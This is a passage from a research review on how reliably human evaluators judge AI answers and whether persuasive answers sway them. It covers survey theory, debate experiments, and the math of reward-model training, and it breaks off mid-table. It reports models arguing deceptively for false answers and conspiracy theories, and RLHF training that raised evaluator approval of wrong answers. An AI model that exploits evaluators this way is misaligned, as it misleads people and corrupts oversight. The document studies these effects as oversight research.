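| If each is 10 times as likely to come to mind | 15% | 46% |

Knowledge still helps in the last row, but even the better-informed person now opposes the policy more often than not. An evaluator chooses right after reading the answers, when the considerations in them are most recent.

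In 1987, Zaller and Feldman tested the theory by interviewing people twice, a month apart, and asking what came to mind about three policies. When people stopped to think before answering, about three-quarters showed some conflict on each policy. In the half of the survey where people explained their answers afterward, those whose remarks in both interviews all favored the same side repeated their answer 87 to 96 percent of the time. Those whose remarks were evenly divided repeated theirs 50 to 59 percent of the time, although each of these groups had only 7 to 11 people.

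Conflicting thoughts within a single interview barely predicted who would change their answer in the next. Many people felt no doubt in either interview because each time they had thought of only one side.

The theory fits some opinions better than others. In a later paper, Zaller acknowledges that the version in his 1992 book overlooked attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

### The measurement-error reply

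Other researchers think people's views are stable and that vague survey questions make their answers inconsistent. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated that vague questions and answer categories accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. Someone with a fixed view on Russia could choose 3 on a seven-point scale one year and 5 the next, because the numbers have no exact meaning.

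If this is right, averaging many questions on one subject should reveal the stable view. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 and found stable opinions on broad subjects throughout the public. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* similar questions, each with reliability *r*, is:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. If each question has a reliability of 0.4, the average of a person's answers to ten questions has a reliability of 0.87.

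However, Zaller and Feldman's theory also predicts a stable average. If a person has 60 considerations for a policy and 40 against, their answers will keep varying around the same average, so a stable average cannot show whether they hold one fixed view or a stable mix of conflicting considerations.

Comparing people who answer the same question is more informative, because vague wording alone should make them all about equally inconsistent. Converse found that people who had raised a subject themselves earlier in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it, almost as stable as party loyalty. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) reports less reliable answers from older people and from those with less schooling. Achen's side could reply that a question is less vague to someone who knows the subject.

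The second kind of evidence is harder to explain as measurement error. Random errors should roughly cancel out across a large group, but the question about American reporters moved the group's answers by 36 percentage points in one direction. Zaller and Feldman also cite an experiment by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who considered an issue important but had mixed feelings about it, and had no effect on other people.

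Some of the instability in survey answers probably comes from vague questions, and some from changes in which considerations come to mind. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* describes the dispute over the cause as longstanding. The cause matters for judging AI persuasiveness because unstable answers alone do not show that people are easy to persuade.

| Explanation | Why answers change | What a persuasive AI answer could do |
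|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | The person has no view and picks almost at random | Little through its arguments, because the choice hardly depends on them |
| Mixed considerations | Different reasons come to mind each time | A lot, by supplying the reasons |
| Measurement error | The view is stable but the question is vague | Little, unless it changes how the person understands the question |

If Zaller and Feldman's account applies to evaluators comparing unfamiliar answers, those evaluators should often contradict their own earlier choices. They should also respond to the order and wording of the task, and rely heavily on reasons the answers supply. The first prediction fits all three explanations, so the other two predictions are better tests.

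### Repeating the same judgment

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether evaluators repeat their choices. Participants compared two AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent for answers they had first called "much better" and 59 percent for those they had called "slightly better".

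This is close to the 13 in 20 that Converse found after two years, even though only three days had passed. The task should also have been fairly easy for the participants, because the questions were their own and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. But the sample is very small, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some of the inconsistent choices may also have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

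The researchers then excluded slight preferences when they trained and tested their own reward model, because those preferences were so inconsistent. Companies that discard preference strength before training would give the least stable choices the same weight as the most stable ones.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical conversations rated by the same person. In 20 percent of the pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

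Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical conversations, judging 57 percent to be non-attitudes and 32 percent to be preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive. The classification relies on interpretation, since researchers can't tell from a rating what the person was thinking. The 20 percent figure also means that people gave similar ratings to four out of five near-duplicates. The ratings of the greeting show that people can rate trivial content arbitrarily, but they are weak evidence of how people judge a substantive answer.

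The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI would be. On three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 17 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request that used different technical language.

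Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. But random ratings average near the middle of a scale, so random answering alone would lower the average for requests that most people consider very harmful.

Carelessness could explain some of these results, but probably not all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the type of inconsistency varied with the content.

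### Order, layout and instructions

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that labeling data for AI training is a lot like filling in a survey. In both, people must understand a question, recall relevant information, combine it into a judgment and fit that judgment to the available options. They can take shortcuts at any step. Eckman and colleagues expect opinion questions to be especially sensitive to context, because people often form their opinions when asked.

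Kern and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of the same task, which was to decide whether each tweet contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every version used the same definitions and tweets.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
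| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The layout with the most hate speech labels had 25 percent more of them than the single screen, which produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is the most common layout in practice. People probably stop looking once they have ticked one box, whereas separate questions make them consider each possibility.

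Annotators using different layouts also disagreed about which tweets contained hate speech. Comparing each tweet's most common label between pairs of layouts gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each layout had different annotators, so some disagreement would have occurred anyway. When Kern and colleagues trained AI models on the five sets of labels, the models' hate speech predictions agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement on individual tweets was therefore probably noise rather than a consistent effect of layout.

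Order also matters over longer sessions. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators became less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive as they went on. The cause could be fatigue, or a contrast effect in which a mildly rude tweet looks harmless after a vicious one.

Rewording the instructions seems to matter less when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which ten experienced freelancers rated 650 items using paraphrased versions of the same instructions. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. Agreement this high would be unlikely if wording alone largely determined their judgments. However, the freelancers were chosen for their record of good work, so typical evaluators may be less consistent.

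Survey respondents and annotators seem to differ in how often they decline to answer when given the option. In Zaller and Feldman's survey, 38 percent of the least politically aware people gave no opinion when the question explicitly allowed it, compared with 4 percent when it did not. But when an experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite gave annotators a "don't know" option, fewer than 3 percent chose it. Annotators have the material in front of them, so they may always find some basis for a judgment. They may also worry that a client will think less of them if they admit uncertainty. If the first explanation is right, few of their answers are non-attitudes in Converse's sense, but those answers depend heavily on what the annotators have just read.

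### Reasons taken from the answer itself

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice between two AI answers. Fifty participants read pairs of answers, picked the better answer in each, and explained why on the next page. On one trial in five, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". In 91 percent of the 200 swaps, participants did not report anything wrong.

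Many of them then justified the choice with details from the answer they had rejected. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" that mentioned the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In other cases, people who hadn't reported the swap gave explanations that matched their original choice, so they still had some memory of it.

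The technique comes from earlier experiments on choice blindness. According to Wu, people noticed 13 percent of swaps when choosing between faces, but 33 to 50 percent when the swaps reversed their stated moral or political attitudes. People judging AI answers noticed 9 percent. The experiments differ in other ways, but the rates fall in the order we would expect if people defend opinions they already hold and have little to defend when judging unfamiliar text.

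The result is weaker evidence about the original choice. Participants could not see the two answers side by side after a swap and had no reason to suspect one. The answers may also have been similar in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 percent of the time. Being able to justify either answer afterward does not prove that the first choice was arbitrary, and in real training that choice is recorded before anyone could swap it.

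Wu's results show that evaluators can easily find reasons for a preference in whatever text they are given. People are also often unaware of what influenced them. Wu describes an older experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

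Evidence from labeling supports the same conclusion. To save time, developers sometimes show annotators a suggested label and ask them to correct it if necessary. Eckman and colleagues report that annotators can come to trust the suggestions too much and miss errors. A suggested label comes without an argument, so an AI answer that includes an explanation could plausibly have more influence. A direct test would add or remove considerations in an answer while holding its quality fixed, then measure how many of the evaluators' choices changed.

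### Expertise, clear criteria and checkable answers

Evaluators do not make up all their judgments on the spot. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of AI-generated responses had an average correlation of 0.97. People who answered arbitrarily could not agree this well. A correlation can be high partly because some responses are obviously much better than others, but even then, evaluators must be recognizing large differences in quality.

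Agreement was lower on closer or more open-ended comparisons. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and their alpha was 0.47. Most disagreements were between someone who preferred one answer and someone who called a tie, and people agreed well when both picked a side. When annotators in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) chose between open-ended research proposals, their alpha was only 0.24. People can't agree consistently unless their own judgments are fairly stable, but low agreement doesn't show that their judgments are unstable, because two people with firm but different tastes will also disagree.

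Vague criteria can make evaluators disagree even when each one is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. This is a version of Achen's argument, and the remedy is a clearer question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) weakly supports this. In that paper, people rating how similar two answers were came within one point of each other 84 percent of the time for form and 78 percent for overall similarity. Asking about one feature at a time seems to help a little, as it did when Kern and colleagues put the two questions about tweets on separate screens.

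Under Zaller and Feldman's theory, experts should give more stable answers because they have more considerations of their own and more of these come to mind when they answer. In surveys, politically knowledgeable people do give more stable answers. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side of an issue two years later, but he based this figure on their voting records rather than repeated interviews. Both findings concern politics, and an expert's advantage probably doesn't extend far beyond their own field. A tax lawyer evaluating an answer about medieval history, for example, has few considerations to weigh against those in the text.

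Asking evaluators to think harder may not make up for a lack of knowledge. Zaller and Feldman expected people to give more stable answers if they stopped to think first, but found no such improvement, and less knowledgeable people became less consistent. A difference between the two versions of the survey may have caused some of this. Still, Timothy Wilson and colleagues also found in experiments that people reported their attitudes less reliably when they explained the reasons for them, especially if they knew little about the subject. Requiring evaluators to write a justification could therefore make some judgments worse.

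Being able to check an answer gives evaluators a firmer basis for judgment than expertise or reflection. If a program passes its tests or a quotation appears in the cited document, it matters much less which considerations come to mind. But this helps only if evaluators do the check. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents often skip instructions and don't click on definitions, particularly when they think they already understand the question. An evaluator who finds an answer clear and convincing may skip a check for the same reason. Some labeling tasks include items with known answers to catch evaluators who skip checks.

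## What happens when people judge persuasive AI answers

Experiments on political opinion measure how much an AI system changes people's views, but they rarely show whether people become more accurate, because most of the questions have no agreed answer. Other experiments use questions with known answers and have an AI system argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Researchers can then count how often the argument changes a wrong judgment to a right one, or the reverse.

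### Truthful and deceptive advice in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 ordinary online participants a ten-question online quiz with two possible answers per question and a reward for accuracy. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. The persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Participants were not allowed to search the web, and they knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

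| Adviser | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's deceptive advice lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, and its truthful advice raised it by 12.2. Deception looks stronger here because it had more answers to spoil. About 70 percent of answers would have been right anyway, which left only 30 percent for truthful advice to correct. Dividing each change by the share of answers it could affect gives a persuasion rate:

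truthful advice: 12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 41%

deceptive advice: 15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 22%

By this measure, Claude was almost twice as persuasive when it argued for the truth. The human persuaders had lower rates but a similar gap (26 and 11 percent), and so did DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up experiment (34 and 23 percent). This doesn't prove that people can tell good arguments from bad ones, because people who are guessing are easier to persuade of anything. Many of those who would have answered incorrectly were probably guessing, while many of those who would have answered correctly knew the answer.

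Even with this advantage, Claude would have had to argue for the correct answer about 55 percent of the time to keep accuracy unchanged, because so many of the initial answers were already right.

With each quiz question, people also became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, but not clearly less likely to follow its right advice. This seems to be partly because they noticed some of its mistakes. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Evaluators could learn to distrust an AI system in the same way, but only if they know enough to notice some of its mistakes.

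### Arguments for false headlines and conspiracy theories

The quiz takers were warned that their adviser might mislead them, but participants in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) learned this only afterward. The 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short explanation.

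A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, but this comparison has the same problem as the raw quiz results, because a true headline already rated 4 can rise by only one point but fall by three. The explanations were unremarkable by current standards. They came from GPT-3, although the researchers kept only the more coherent ones, according to the preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

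Participants who did well on a test of careful reasoning were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who thought they knew a lot about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though the experiment did not measure how much they actually knew. People were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation did not logically support its verdict.

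A fairer test of whether truth has an advantage starts with people who lean neither way. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked with an AI system instructed to argue for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classified 91 percent of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

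| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third row, arguments for the truth did not consistently change beliefs more, on average, than arguments against it. But they produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

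The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and with an explicit admission of deception, whereas evaluators aren't told which answers were misleading.

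Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut how much it increased belief in conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but hardly changed how much it reduced belief when arguing against them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and belief fell. When it did comply, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect, even though only about 6 percent of its claims were clearly false. True statements can together support a false conclusion, so checking individual claims is not enough to protect an evaluator.

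GPT-5.2 went further without any special instruction. It complied with only about a fifth of the requests to promote a conspiracy theory and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in it fell by 14 points on average. In both cases, the advantage for truth came mostly from what the AI system was willing to argue and little from the listeners.

Participants' opinions of the AI didn't reliably indicate which side it was arguing either. In the first experiment, they rated arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and more informative. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the AI arguing against the theories received slightly better ratings.

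People were more careful about what they would say in public. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that proportion by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Evaluators might be similarly cautious if they had to defend their judgments to colleagues, but the experiment tested only hypothetical social media posts.

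### One adviser or two opposed debaters

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which one is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time.

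*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well judges could answer difficult questions about short stories they had not read. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and advisers. Judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. They usually began with no idea of the answer, since the stories were fictional, and a session averaged about 1,000 words. They chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing from a single adviser. Their stated confidence was fairly accurate, except that they were overconfident when they felt most certain.

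When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 was less skilled than the humans, both at deceiving a judge as the only adviser and at exposing an opponent's errors. If so, more capable systems would make single advisers more dangerous and debates more useful. Akbir Khan and colleagues then tested stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) say the result supports debate, because it helped weaker judges who could not see the text and helped them more when the debaters were made more persuasive. They add that when the debaters have no hidden information, debate has no consistent advantage over judges answering the question themselves.

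People have no opinions about an unfamiliar story, so these results provide little evidence about judges who start with a view. Two later projects recorded human judges' opinions before they heard any argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, none chosen for medical expertise. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease in sessions of about 11 minutes, and GPT-4o supplied arguments with cited sources. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments and gave them short arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5.

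| Experiment | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The first result is more reliable, with 448 sessions for each format. In the second, the debate group began well below 50 percent, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat if the judges had simply guessed again. The final 9-point gap between the two formats could also be due to chance, since each had fewer than a hundred judges. But in both experiments, a single adviser who was wrong half of the time did not make people more accurate.

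The single adviser also made people worse at judging how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from one adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. After the debates in the other project, confident judgments were more often right. Accuracy was 61 percent overall, but 75 percent among the roughly one in four judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

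Ordinary preference comparisons fall between the two formats. The evaluator sees two answers, which may contradict each other, but neither is a reply to the other. If both contain the same mistake, nothing in the task draws attention to it.

### Whether resistance protects truth or prior opinion

The argument for a ceiling treats resistance to persuasion as a form of safety. But a person who ignores every argument cannot be corrected either. Suppose that an evaluator working alone is right a share *q* of the time, that an adviser argues for the truth a share *t* of the time, and that the evaluator gives in to a share *m* of the arguments against their own answer. If *m* is the same for true and false arguments, and an adviser who agrees with the evaluator changes nothing, then the adviser corrects *m·t*(1 − *q*) of the answers and spoils *m*(1 − *t*)*q* of them. The difference simplifies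 to:

final accuracy = q + m(t − q)

Being open to persuasion therefore helps whenever the adviser is right more often than the evaluator. For example, if evaluators are right 60 percent of the time on their own and their adviser is right 90 percent of the time, a stubborn evaluator (*m* = 0.1) reaches 63 percent and an open-minded one (*m* = 0.5) reaches 75 percent. If the adviser is right only 30 percent of the time, the stubborn evaluator falls to 57 percent and the open-minded one to 45 percent.

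Real judges are more open to true arguments than to false ones. In the COVID-19 experiment, when the single adviser contradicted judges, 75 percent of those who had started out wrong ended up right, while 51 percent of those who had started out right ended up wrong. The overall accuracy of these judges still fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent, because the adviser contradicted 140 right answers and only 83 wrong ones.

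These figures also show little resistance. The experimenters had chosen people with definite views on COVID-19, but about 60 percent of them changed their answer when one AI system argued against it. Their general views were evidently a poor guide to specific claims, such as how well a cloth mask works compared with a surgical one.

The results for judges with different levels of initial confidence are the most direct evidence on whether resistance to persuasion protects right answers or wrong ones. For each level, the table gives the share of initially right answers that judges abandoned and the share of initially wrong answers that they corrected.

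| Initial confidence | Abandoned, single adviser | Corrected, single adviser | Abandoned, debate | Corrected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 40.7% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 35.6% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 50.0% |
| Strong (70–100) | 26.7% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 33.3% |

With a single adviser, confident judges were 14 percentage points less likely to be misled than unsure ones, and 12 points less likely to be corrected. In debates, confident judges kept right answers about as often as unsure ones did, but they corrected far fewer wrong ones. Some of these groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

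The conspiracy experiments support the same conclusion. Participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less in both directions. Hearing one side rather than the other made a difference in belief of about 39 points among the most persuadable quarter of participants and 18 among the least persuadable quarter.

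People have some ability to recognize the truth, but most of the resistance these experiments measure is people holding on to whatever they already believed. Evaluators who were as hard to persuade as voters in a presidential race would keep their mistaken judgments as well as their correct ones.

### Training that raised approval more than accuracy

In all of these experiments, researchers assigned the AI system a side. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human approval could produce misleading answers without anyone intending it. They trained small 2023-generation language models on two tasks and had people judge answers the models gave before and after the training.

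In the first task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and could consult the passage. In the second, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The first two rows of the table differ in whether the reward model was trained on judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers.

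| Task | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was a mistake. In the first row, evaluators were right less than half the time. They also became more confident in their mistakes, and were completely confident in more of the wrong answers to reading questions. Lack of effort does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes both before and after the training.

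Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the training. On the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story. Under these conditions, the system could only learn to sound right. When they restored the stories and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions.

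Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that many developers shorten texts in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. The second point describes hurried evaluators fairly, but it does not explain why the AI system should also lack the story. The critique therefore undermines the claim that standard training produces this result. The evaluators' error rates remain valid, because real people judged those answers with access to the full passage.

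Later work has looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. It also increased misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that were true but gave a false impression. On a set of political questions, these increases were between 4 and 10 percent. These figures measure the wording of answers, not how often it fooled people. *RLHS* (2025) tests a possible remedy by collecting feedback only after showing the likely consequences of relying on an answer. Models trained this way did better than conventionally trained ones on tests for made-up facts and for telling users what they want to hear.

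### Answers that evaluators can and cannot check

Some of the results fit the expectation that evaluators resist persuasion better when they can check an answer themselves. The judges who saw verified quotations from a story started with no idea of the answer and reached 74 percent accuracy with a single adviser who was wrong half the time. The judges of unfamiliar science had only the adviser's word and finished at 49 percent. But the first group were also mostly trained debaters, had longer sessions, and had no prior opinions to overcome, so the quotations may explain only part of the difference.

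The programming results count against a simple version of the idea. The students could run the programs, which is about as direct a check as an evaluator could have, and they made fewer errors than the people judging reading questions. Yet training the model still raised their error rate by 14 percentage points, about as much as in the worse of the two reading conditions, probably because their checks covered too little. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used about 34 to decide whether a program was correct.

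A time limit can also make a checkable question uncheckable in practice. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a set that most people got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. The set's creators selected the questions for this pattern, so it doesn't show how much time matters in general, but it does show that the same question can be easy for an evaluator with enough time and nearly hopeless for one without it.

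None of these experiments gave everyone the same persuasive answers and let only a randomly chosen half check the facts. The evidence for dividing tasks into checkable and uncheckable ones is therefore indirect, since it comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. It better supports the narrower claim that evaluators are safer when they can finish a thorough check in the time they have. Three minutes is too short to thoroughly check a passage of several thousand words, and two or three tests are too few for a complicated program.

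## Whether small effects on single judgments average out in training

The last step in the argument for a ceiling is that small effects on single judgments do little harm in training. Developers collect tens of thousands of judgments, so one might expect their errors to cancel out. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is noisy but low in bias relies on this cancellation.

Small errors in single judgments cancel out in training only if they are in different directions. If they are all in the same direction, the harm depends on how strongly training amplifies them, which has to be calculated.

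### Random errors and consistent tilts

Some evaluator errors are random, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. Over many comparisons, these errors favor one kind of answer about as often as another, so collecting more comparisons reduces their effect. More comparisons don't remove a small bias that many evaluators share, such as a preference for answers that sound confident. They only measure that bias more precisely.

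Suppose a persuasive style wins 52 percent of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, a tilt of 2 percentage points from an even split. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured share, is about 0.5/√n for n comparisons. The table compares the standard error with the tilt.

| Comparisons | Standard error | Size of the tilt in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 pp | 0.4 |
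| 1,000 | 1.6 pp | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 pp | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 pp | 12.6 |

A researcher would probably miss the tilt in 1,000 comparisons, but it would be unmistakable in 100,000. Enough data to make random errors harmless is therefore also enough to make the tilt easy for a reward model to learn. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, and with just one comparison per prompt, the tilt would be more than seven standard errors from zero.

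Evaluators often contradict their own earlier choices, but this inconsistency leaves the influence of persuasion relative to quality nearly unchanged. If 30 percent of choices were coin flips, the persuasive style would win 51.4 percent of comparisons instead of 52, and an advantage in quality that normally wins 60 percent would win 57. Both margins over 50 percent would shrink by the same proportion.

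Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how random error affects training. They used a large reward model in place of human evaluators and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. In one version, they added noise that reversed 33.6 percent of the choices. The benefit of optimizing against the smaller models still grew with the number of choices, along a curve of the same shape, though the fit was slightly looser. Random errors therefore largely averaged out, even when they affected a third of the data. The noise favored no particular style, so the experiment did not test whether consistent tilts also average out.

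More comparisons also cannot remove the biases of a small group of evaluators. Suppose people's biases toward some style average zero but have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A group of 40 evaluators, the number Ouyang and colleagues hired, would typically have an average bias of about 0.8 points in one direction or the other, however many comparisons each made. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about changes in evaluators' own state, which a reward model could learn and training could then amplify.

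### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance. The difference in scores equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For a style that wins 52 percent of the time, this is:

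ln(0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 0.08

The reward model is trained to make the evaluators' recorded choices as likely as possible, by maximizing the sum of ln P(winner beats loser) over all the comparisons. This sum depends on which response the evaluator chose, not on whether the reasons were good. If a persuasive style helps predict those choices, giving it some weight improves the fit.

Suppose that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its persuasiveness and its quality, both measured in standard deviations across the answers that the AI system gave before this training. Persuasiveness has a weight of 0.08, so an answer that is one standard deviation more persuasive than an equally good rival wins 52 percent of the time.

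### How optimization enlarges a small weight

Reinforcement learning pushes the system toward answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. Developers usually measure this drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the system's answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as they diverge. Training then aims for the highest value of:

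average score − β × KL divergence

Here β is the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to:

old probability × e^(score / β)

Assume that a feature x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 in the original answers, and that the features are independent of each other. The old distribution is then proportional to e^(−x²/2). If the feature has weight w, multiplying by e^(wx/β) gives:

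e^(−x²/2) × e^(wx/β) = e^(−(x − w/β)²/2) × a constant

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, centered on w/β. Training therefore shifts each feature by its weight divided by β, in SDs. The table applies this rule to invented weights, including one for tasks where evaluators see quality clearly and one for tasks where they barely see it.

| Feature | Weight | Share of wins when one SD ahead | Shift at β = 0.1 | Shift at β = 0.02 |
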